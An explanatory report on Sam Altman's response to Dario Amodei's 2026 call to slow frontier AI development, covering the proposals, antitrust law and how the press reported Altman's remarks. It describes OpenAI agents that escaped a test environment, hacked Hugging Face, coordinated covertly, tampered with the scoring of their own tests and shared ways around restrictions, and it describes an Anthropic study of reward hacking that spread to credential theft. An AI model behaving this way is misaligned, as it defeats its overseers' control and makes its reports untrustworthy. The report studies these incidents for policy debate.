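# Sam Altman's position on Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development, October 2026

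## What did Amodei ask AI companies to do, and why then?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their most capable models. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, publicly agreed the same day. Three weeks later Altman told Politico that the world should accept some harm for the sake of AI's benefits, and he distinguished his position on regulation from Anthropic's. Whether these later remarks are consistent with his earlier agreement depends a good deal on what Amodei had asked for. Amodei had made several requests, some much more definite than others.

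Altman co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Amodei started out as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and worked at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and run them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own and use software much as a person would.

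Amodei called for "pacing the frontier," which means slowing improvements in what AI models can do so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A pause would stop those improvements altogether. Two of the risks he worries about are misuse, in which people deliberately use AI for harm such as scams and hacking, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. The events that moved him in the summer of 2026 related to loss of control.

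### The summer of 2026

In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves too slowly for the technology. Within four years, he wrote, models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Reece (2026), a blogger who linked to it on 28 July, quotes it as saying that society "may need the option to buy time" to address emerging risks and strengthen oversight. Asking for that option is weaker than asking for a slowdown. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei signed the letter, along with his co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann.

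The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, came to light that same month. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. During the tests, its agents escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI later attributed the incident mainly to a research model that it kept for internal use (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). It had reduced the models' safeguards beforehand to see the full extent of their abilities. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) says OpenAI disclosed the incident in August, but *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) links to a news story about it from 21 July. The outside investigation came out in August.

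METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out that investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Franzen, METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also found that agents divided up the work, tried to interfere with the scoring of their own tests, and sometimes risked their own scores to run experiments whose results might help the others. OpenAI's own inquiry found that the agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or "collective". The incident caused no catastrophic harm.

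It then emerged that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier left some 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers and advice on getting around restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged this after it became public. Researchers then found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used in the same way. On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a widely used repository of software packages, in May. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz highlights that OpenAI had trained models for months while they shared a channel, and noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. This is arguably worse than the break-in, because an agent built to attack things in a test may attack the wrong thing once, but months of unnoticed communication point to a failure of supervision.

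On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and keeps building better versions of itself. He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior figures tone this down for the press. His first post drew 172 million views.

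Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), answered that Coxon was right about what the companies' staff believed. He estimated the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Mok objects that such percentages are personal guesses over arbitrary periods, and that they mostly reinforce what people already think. That is a fair criticism of the numbers, but Coxon's charge did not depend on them. He was accusing two companies of going ahead despite what their own staff believed, and Hubinger had agreed that they believed it.

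In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) describes this as the week the safety debate reached the general public and anger surged in Congress. Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's resignation. Berkowitz does not think it was necessarily a direct response, and Amodei gives two other reasons for changing his mind.

### The argument of the essay

Amodei (2026) begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* with the benefits of AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. If AI can do what he expects, every year of delay means deaths it could have prevented, and anyone arguing for a slowdown has to show that the benefits of the extra time outweigh those deaths.

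Until this year, Amodei's approach had been what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic would build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, which would lead AI companies to compete on safety. He has not given up on that approach, but "over the last few months" he concluded that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough by itself, because prevention also needs time to keep up with capabilities.

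The reasoning is that the danger comes from capabilities advancing faster than safety work. A company can double its safety staff and still fall behind if its models change faster than the staff can find out how they behave. More money speeds up safety work, though perhaps not by much, and a slowdown would narrow the gap by slowing capabilities.

Amodei's first reason for thinking the gap was widening is that, since roughly the summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster. He writes that this is mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all". On television, he similarly called the growth "exponential" and a warning sign, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei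 says "exponential" growth of AI*. Vonk connects the claim with a figure that Anthropic gave in June, of eight times as much code per quarter. That figure is only suggestive, because code is one input to AI research and eight times the code need not mean anything like eight times the progress.

Amodei's second reason was the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the warning that made the headlines. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with about the same degree of misalignment could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He estimates that this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to come if AI grows more powerful without guardrails. Counting from the essay's date, 6 to 12 months is March to September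 2027.

The warning is conditional. Its time frame of six to twelve months depends on his first reason, and is plausible only if capabilities are accelerating as he says. The other assumption, that misalignment stays about where it was, is easier to dispute. OpenAI was running its agents with reduced safeguards, so their behaviour in July is a poor guide to that of a released model. Developers can also train against a failure they know about, and defenders will have better tools. Amodei (2026) himself writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-directed AI is likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. However, the wiki and RubyGems cases suggest that the behaviour was neither new in July nor confined to one test. A reader can doubt the botnet and the date and still accept the narrower claim that the agents' limited abilities had a lot to do with how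 little damage they did.

He also treats the breach as a problem for the whole industry, not just OpenAI. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he wants every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to it. A study that the essay links to, summarised by Vonk, gives experimental support for this view. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real training environments with known loopholes that let a model score well by cheating. By the end, 40% of all attempts involved some form of cheating, and the rate was above 5% in 78% of the environments. In simulated tests, the model went on to steal credentials and attack outside systems to get an answer key. Anthropic chose flawed environments on purpose, so the percentages do not describe its ordinary training. But the study does show that a common training flaw can produce behaviour like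 that in the Hugging Face incident at a company other than OpenAI, and Anthropic blamed its own recent incidents partly on imperfect filtering of such environments.

Amodei thinks earlier proposals to slow down lacked a good use for the extra time. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he calls them an almost endless gold mine of insight. He thinks that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The extra time would also let the public deliberate about how to use the technology.

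One field Amodei has in mind is interpretability, the attempt to work out what is going on inside a model. He compares it to a brain scan and admits that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what they see. He estimates that a focused effort could improve it a great deal in one to two years, as Vonk reports. If that takes ten years instead, a slowdown of one or two would achieve much less than he hopes, and he would have to ask for a longer one or for something closer to the pause he rejects.

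Critics had a different explanation for the timing. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted by Berkowitz, took the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit it. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to the business, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the plan, because the leading company loses least when all companies slow down together. That is a reason to examine the plan's terms closely, but it has no bearing on whether 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

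### What he asked for

Amodei defines pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. It does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Wheatley reads this as leaving more time between major advances. Amodei was blunter in November, when he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believed people can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

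He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Anthropic bound itself to the first one only.

That step is for each frontier company to embed a team of outside evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Vonk reports that Amodei promised the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and a contract giving them the right to publish what they find. Anthropic may redact material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but it may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. According to Amodei, the evaluators had started work by November.

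Enforcement is the weak part. Vonk observes that Anthropic chooses the evaluators and writes the contract, so the assurance comes from its own appointees. Karpf disputes the precedent Amodei cites, the supervisors who sit inside banks. He replies that they are there because the government requires it under threat of severe fines, and that this sort of monitoring does not work without that threat. He also asks who pays the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employee at the next desk earns, he argues, they will sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic. If Anthropic's own backers pay them a matching salary, they are hard to call independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

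Karpf is persuasive about a purely voluntary scheme, but Amodei also wants governments to require the same of every other frontier company. A right to publish has some force even without fines, because a company that has promised to be careful has something to lose from a report that it was not. The more basic limit is that evaluators do not slow development. Franzen points out that Anthropic committed to the first step without pausing its model development or reducing the rate of its own training runs. Amodei claims that evaluators make a pacing commitment verifiable, but this only matters if someone has made such a commitment.

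The commitments would come with the second step, in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Given his definition of pacing, "unchecked" seems to mean progress that nobody has yet tested and secured, so a company with good safeguards could move faster than one without. Rivals who agree to hold back can break competition law, so Amodei wanted a government waiver to cover that part. In September the second step was a proposal, and no agreement had been reached.

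The third step extends to authoritarian governments, especially China. According to Vonk, the possible deals in the essay range in ambition from a ban on using AI for biological weapons to a speed limit on AI that builds AI. Amodei calls the strongest version unlikely and stresses how hard it would be to verify compliance. He also wants the United States to keep its lead, and in his November restatement he supports both cooperating with China and "holding the line on export controls", the restrictions on selling it advanced chips. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger is asserted more than demonstrated. He asks what a lead consists of, which capabilities it covers, and how long it lasts. The answers matter for pacing because the size of the American lead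 determines how far American companies could slow down on their own before Amodei would want them to speed up again.

Governments would have a part in all three steps, by making evaluators compulsory, giving legal protection to agreements between companies, and negotiating abroad. On the day of the essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for two further measures in a post that Berkowitz quotes. She wanted a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China, and a national law that requires testing of frontier models, with the power to block the most advanced ones if they prove unsafe. Of all these proposals, only the power to block models could stop an unwilling company, and the state would hold it. Karpf is therefore only partly right that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, although he is right that in September there was nothing beyond the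 industry's own promises.

Amodei's central request, slower capability gains, is also his least specific. In outlining his three steps, he names no rate. The "extra year or two" is his estimate of how much time would help, and he does not present it as the length of a slowdown companies should agree to. The closest he comes to a trigger is the idea that a company should not push a model further until it has had adequate time to secure it and evaluators have confirmed this, a condition that depends heavily on who decides what is adequate. He warns readers not to expect anything dramatic, saying progress "will still seem fast".

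Amodei first gave figures in his second essay, on 30 November, eleven weeks after Altman had given his agreement. The essay sketched a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and take in embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast companies may use AI to improve AI, so that recursive self-improvement never runs unchecked, and it would provide for pacing in general. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*, Amodei proposed that companies be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

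## What exactly did Altman endorse in September?

Altman replied to Amodei's essay with a post of about fifty words on X. It began "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the rest. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called it a great idea to commit to independent evaluators with employee-like access and added that "we will do the same". He promised to share more soon.

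Altman had agreed with a principle and made one pledge, which was to give evaluators access. The pledge is firmer than the agreement because outsiders can find out whether a company has let evaluators in. On its face, it is still less than Anthropic had offered, because Anthropic's evaluators have a contractual right to publish their findings and Altman mentioned only access. He may have meant "the same" to include publication, but this was unclear from the post.

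Altman also did not mention a rate of progress, an agreement with other companies, or governments in his post. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported the same day that three chief executives, including Altman, were calling for a global slowdown. That fairly describes the position of Amodei, who wanted deals with other governments. Altman did not call for a global slowdown in his post, although he had asked for something close to it in June.

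### Altman's earlier statements

In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation to oversee AI development so that the world could take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In late July, Pachocki and more than 1,200 other employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. OpenAI responded that AI development may accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world will need to pace it, according to NDTV. On 29 July, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

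In late July, after the Hugging Face breach became public, OpenAI still treated a slowdown as something the world might need later. By 12 September, Altman was describing it as needed now, and OpenAI had slowed some of its own work.

In an August piece from Sources, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, Altman explains OpenAI's decision to slow some of its frontier research and postpone a large reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts many tasks, such as repairing a program, and a scoring process grades each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to do whatever scored well. Developers rely on this stage to turn a text-writing model into an agent that can carry out tasks. If cheating scores well, the model also learns to cheat, as happened in Anthropic's experiment with flawed training environments. Delaying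 such a run therefore delays new capabilities at a stage where the model can also learn bad behavior.

ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reports that by 27 August OpenAI had frozen some experiments, paused a major training run and tightened its safeguards. OpenAI's researchers had found that its next model, Astra, might be capable of more advanced cyberattacks, and Astra's release depended on new safety checks. Both Sources and ThePrint quote Altman's explanation that getting AI safety right "is more important than any company's momentum", though ThePrint attributes it to a TIME interview. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) links to an 18 August story about a two-week pause in training.

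These measures slowed OpenAI down, and it took them before Amodei published his call. But OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, and a company has reason to stop and make repairs after such an accident, whatever it thinks about the pace of the industry. OpenAI was also losing ground commercially. Altman admitted to TIME that it had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining, and ThePrint puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, against roughly $40 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI was already losing time to its own measures, and an industry-wide slowdown would have made its rivals lose time too. None of this shows that Altman was insincere, but it probably made agreeing with Amodei easier.

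In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, published on 3 September, Altman said he suspected that "from here on" his company would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Axios took him to mean that companies like OpenAI would have to slow their releases to let controls catch up. He was making a forecast, and not an especially gloomy one. In the same interview, published the week OpenAI released Astra, he said that much more capable models were coming soon and that things had gone quite well so far.

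Altman sounded more worried when he spoke to Fortune on Friday 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports that he did not think OpenAI could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on alignment and on understanding and monitoring what its models do. He also called a 10% risk of a catastrophic outcome unacceptable. Earlier that week, Hubinger had put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, so anyone who accepts both statements must conclude that the companies could not continue as they were. According to Fortune, Altman said OpenAI must be willing to pause, slow down or withhold its most powerful systems until it can make a convincing case for their safety.

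This goes further than the post of 12 September. Altman agreed in the post that pacing was needed, and in the interview he set a condition for further progress, though the word "much" leaves OpenAI a good deal of discretion. The interview also makes it hard to argue that he was simply following Amodei. Oreskovic cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had told staff that week OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work. He said it might coordinate with other labs, but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree.

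Fortune also asked Altman why he did not meet to work out a plan with Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder and chair Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models. "I think that will happen," Altman answered. He would not announce "private discussions" in advance, but he thought the group should share them at some point.

### The posts of 13 September

Late on Sunday 13 September, Altman explained what he meant by pacing in a longer series of posts. He wrote that "we do not mean 'stopping'", and that progress had been rapid and would continue to be. But Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he accepted a slower pace than might otherwise be possible, because precautions such as monitoring have real costs. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he thought those costs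 were justified to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

Altman's phrase "not stopping" was consistent with what he had written the day before, because Amodei had ruled out a halt too. But Amodei also wanted outside evaluators to confirm that a company had taken adequate time over safety.

The nearest thing in Altman's posts is the safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given purpose. OpenAI now prepares one before any frontier reinforcement-learning run that it expects to increase capability significantly, in addition to its safety work before a release. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), Altman's reason is that the companies' older safety policies focused mainly on releasing finished models and did not cover development. The Hugging Face breach supports his point, because rules about releases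 do little to contain a research model that a company keeps for internal use.

Whether safety cases slow development depends on who can reject them. Altman described a document that OpenAI prepares about its own training runs, and in the published accounts of his posts he gives no outsider the power to reject it. If the embedded evaluators may read the safety cases and publish their assessments, his two commitments together come close to what Amodei asked for. If not, OpenAI alone decides whether it has been careful enough.

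Altman also named two ways AI could go very badly. Humanity could lose control of the future to AI, which he called "unacceptable", or power could become concentrated, for instance if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He wanted to keep any single country or lab from accumulating outsized power. Amodei's three steps do not address the concentration of power, and a pacing agreement among a handful of leading companies could make it worse by protecting their position. Altman's concern about any one country gaining too much power also fits poorly with Amodei's wish for the United States to keep its lead.

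Altman welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" and was excited by ideas like independent auditors, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Kanchwala adds that Altman saw the clearest need for government support at the international level.

### Amodei's requests and Altman's answers

The table covers Altman's statements from the Fortune interview to the posts of 13 September. It treats silence as neither agreement nor refusal.

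| What Amodei asked for | What Altman said | Altman's position |
|---|---|---|
| Slower improvement of frontier models | Pacing is needed and worth its cost, but does not mean stopping | Endorsed |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | OpenAI "will do the same" | Endorsed |
| A right for those evaluators to publish | Nothing specific | Not addressed |
| A legal duty on every frontier company to take in evaluators | Welcomed consistent federal safety requirements and liked the idea of independent auditors | General idea endorsed, this duty not addressed |
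| Common safety standards across companies | Shared standards "will lead to better outcomes" | Endorsed |
| Agreed limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Hinted at a joint plan the day before the essay, but named no limit | Not addressed |
| A narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks | Safety work need not wait for an exemption | Neither endorsed nor rejected |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China | The United States and China should cooperate on safety rules while competing | Endorsed in principle, specific deals not addressed |

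Altman rejected nothing on this list, but several of his endorsements are of general ideas and commit him to little. For example, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's possible deals with China, which ranged from a ban on biological weapons work, through testing of models before release, to a speed limit on self-improving AI. Altman's support for cooperation on safety rules is compatible with any of these, so it gives little idea of how much he would accept.

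The most important gap in Altman's public endorsement is Amodei's second step, in which companies would bind one another to limit the rate of progress. A plausible reason he did not take it up publicly is that a chief executive who accepts a competitor's proposal to limit progress in public may be creating legal evidence against his own company.

### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central US competition law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could fall into this category because rivals would be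 agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. He was writing in June about a pause, but an agreed slowdown raises the same difficulty because it would also give customers less than competition would.

Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act rests on the judgment that competition produces better outcomes. Felstead allows that a court might be more receptive to a safety argument about frontier AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general,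 even if the federal government does not sue.

A company that slows down by itself runs little legal risk, because it has made no agreement with anyone. But a joint slowdown would need firm commitments, verification and consequences for leaving to work, and these also help to prove that an agreement exists. Felstead considers a compromise in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. He finds this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

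Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them. He wrote that the government would not have to take part, but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied in his posts of 13 September that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work on giving the public confidence in the companies.

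Constantin took this to mean that OpenAI would start slowing AI development without waiting for Congress or a waiver. But Altman was talking only about work that gives the public confidence, and OpenAI can write safety cases and admit evaluators on its own without raising much of an antitrust question. He was right that this work didn't have to wait, but Amodei had not suggested that it should, and had committed Anthropic to evaluators without any waiver. The waiver was for talks between rivals, and Altman did not say whether OpenAI wanted one for that purpose. If OpenAI slowed down alone, it would face the objection, which Felstead takes from Anthropic, that a unilateral pause mostly changes who is ahead.

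Not waiting for a waiver was sensible practical advice, because one looked unlikely in September. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, and President Trump was dismissing calls to regulate AI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) later called the request for an exemption a ruse and offered a way to structure safety talks until Washington acts. An American waiver would also have left the companies subject to European competition law. The European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and its only comparable safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

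The first legal challenge came on 18 September, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of AI subscriptions. They say the coordination began with the July letter and mostly took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly agreed with Amodei. They object to rivals settling the matter among themselves, but not to a company slowing down on its own for safety, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful technology companies control its safety.

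Based on the public statements alone, the claim against OpenAI looks weak. In his 12 September post, Altman made a pledge about evaluators and agreed in general terms that pacing is needed, but he did not promise to hold back any product or match a rival's pace. His remark to Fortune about private discussions arguably helps the plaintiffs more, since it suggests that the companies were talking, though it does not show that they agreed on anything. The companies had not commented when Huamani reported the case the day after it was filed, and its status in early December 2026 is unclear.

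## What did Altman say in the October interview, and how was it reported?

On Sunday 4 October, three weeks after Altman agreed with Amodei, Politico published an interview with him for Decoded, a daily technology newsletter and podcast launching the next day. *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026) identifies the interviewer as Brendan Bordelon, a senior technology reporter at Politico. This account relies on what other outlets quoted and paraphrased from the interview. Most of their reports came out within a day, several in translation. The reports differ on what Altman was rejecting, and one describes him as opposing the slowdown he had endorsed in September.

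Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that the conversation also covered the White House Accord, the voluntary safety commitments that technology companies had signed with President Trump five days earlier. Altman had not attended the signing. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, according to Forster (2026) in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. Altman also called Elon Musk a bully who respects only people who hit back, but said he would work with him, as he would have to if the companies ever agreed on a joint slowdown.

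### What he said

The reports disagree about what Bordelon asked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*, writes that Bordelon asked how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's. Sunil writes that the question was about Altman's and Amodei's worldviews, while TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* reports that it was about the two companies' approaches to safety. Quiroz-Gutierrez's version is probably the closest, since he links to the podcast recording. If the question was about rules, Altman's answer was mainly about how much harm the law should try to prevent, a narrower subject than his attitude to harm in general.

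Asked about Anthropic, Altman said there was "a lot of daylight" between the two companies. Most outlets then quote him as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and of "people having the agency", meaning roughly their power to decide for themselves how to use AI. TechSpot prints a longer version, in which he introduces the remark as a difference between OpenAI and "some of the stricter AI safety people". That is a looser group than Anthropic, and it may or may not include Amodei. Outlets that start the quotation at "We believe" leave readers to assume that he was describing Amodei's position.

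Altman said he would not take a trade that guaranteed no major hacks, no misuse and no scams, because he thought people would do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. Taken literally, that means at least a hundred times as much good as bad. He gives no evidence for this forecast in the passages that the outlets quote. He also said that the "lighter-touch" regulation OpenAI favours comes with accepting that some bad things will happen while "society figures out the resilience". He presumably meant that people and institutions would learn to defend themselves.

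Altman said he would not accept "the really catastrophic risks", such as "a serious loss of control to AI". Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him recommending that people accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand" in exchange for the benefits. Altman added that restricting access too severely in the name of safety was another way for AI to "go horribly wrong", because it would deny people the power and benefits they should have.

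Altman's test therefore has two parts, the size of a risk and how well people understand it. Ordinary scams are small enough and well enough understood to pass. The break-ins by OpenAI's own agents over the summer are harder to judge. They did limited damage, but OpenAI had failed for months to notice that its agents were communicating, so it can hardly have understood the risk. Altman does not say in the published quotations whether he thinks they pass.

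In *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, Tangermann (2026) writes that Altman argued the world should effectively give the industry a pass while its models keep breaking into foreign governments and agencies. The remarks Tangermann quotes do not go that far. In them, Altman justified tolerating hacks and scams by saying that people will do far more good than bad with AI. That argument is about people's choices, and it does not obviously cover agents that break into systems without being asked.

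Altman also disagreed with people who think AI will become so powerful and dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it", prevent anything bad from happening and "dole out the benefits". He said he understood their perspective but called the arrangement "a completely unacceptable trade-off". In the quoted words he named neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which are both based in San Francisco. Given the question, listeners would naturally have thought of Anthropic, whose spokesperson sent Politico a reply.

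### The Hungarian and Israeli reports

Mészáros (2026), writing for the Hungarian news site 444.hu, built her headline from two short quotations. It translates as "The world has to accept" that "some bad things also happen" for the sake of AI's benefits. The Hungarian verb is a little stronger than Altman's "should". Her three-paragraph article reports that Altman had agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown and, citing Politico, that he was meanwhile trying to distinguish OpenAI's position on regulation from Anthropic's. She also reports his remark about a single laboratory, including his statement that he understood the people he disagreed with. She adds little of her own beyond a link to an earlier 444.hu story about AI companies' warnings to world powers.

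The Israeli site Ynet published a longer report the same morning, *דברים רעים יקרו, צריך להשלים עם זה* ("Bad things will happen, we have to come to terms with it"; Ginzburg, 2026). The report calls this an unusual statement by Altman, but the headline paraphrases him, despite its quotation marks. Ginzburg reports that he supports slowing the most advanced models, opposes Anthropic's stricter approach and warns against leaving control of AI to a handful of companies. She also reports that Altman said OpenAI now supports stricter regulation than it used to, partly because of serious cyber incidents and problems with how models behaved when acting on their own. Mészáros and many of the English-language outlets leave this out, which makes "lighter-touch" sound like a company asking not to be regulated.

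Kikar HaShabbat, a news site for ultra-Orthodox Israelis, ran the most dramatic headline. Its *מנכ"ל OpenAI מודה* (2026) opens with the word "chilling" and says that OpenAI's chief executive "broke and confessed" that bad things will happen. Altman was giving a reason for preferring OpenAI's policy to a stricter one, not confessing. The article never mentions Amodei, Anthropic or the slowdown, so its readers would not learn from it that there were two positions to reconcile.

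Kikar HaShabbat quotes the central remark more fully than Mészáros or Ginzburg, including the phrase about stricter safety people, which otherwise appears only in TechSpot's English version. The rest of the article is mostly about other things, such as experts' warnings, a resignation at OpenAI and criticism of Altman from public figures. It puts Altman's warning about a wave of security problems from rivals' open-source models directly after his remarks about Musk, as though both came from the same conversation, but Sunil attributes that warning to a separate interview with *Vanity Fair*.

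The translations convey Altman's word "agency" poorly. Mészáros leaves it out of her quotation, so Altman appears to accept harm only for AI's benefits. Kikar HaShabbat renders it as people's ability to make wide use of the technology. Ginzburg translates it as people continuing to hold control. Her version is defensible, since Altman spoke of "control and agency over the future" in another passage that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. But she uses the same Hebrew word for loss of control over AI, so a reader could easily think Altman was talking about keeping AI systems under control rather than about who gets to use them.

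Another Israeli site, Walla, ran *סם אלטמן מודה* (2026) under a headline in which Altman admits that "this is the price we will have to pay" for the AI revolution. Unlike Kikar HaShabbat's summary, Walla's makes clear that he set a limit, because Walla describes the article as explaining which risks he considers acceptable and where his red line is.

### The English-language and Swedish reports

Stanciuc's article for The Next Web is the most careful about its limits, since Stanciuc discloses that the outlet had not seen the full interview. The headline is less careful. It puts "should accept some harm from AI" in quotation marks, but the quotation in the article contains "some bad things happening", which differs slightly in meaning. The article includes Altman's support for Amodei's call as background, with a date, and Anthropic's reply.

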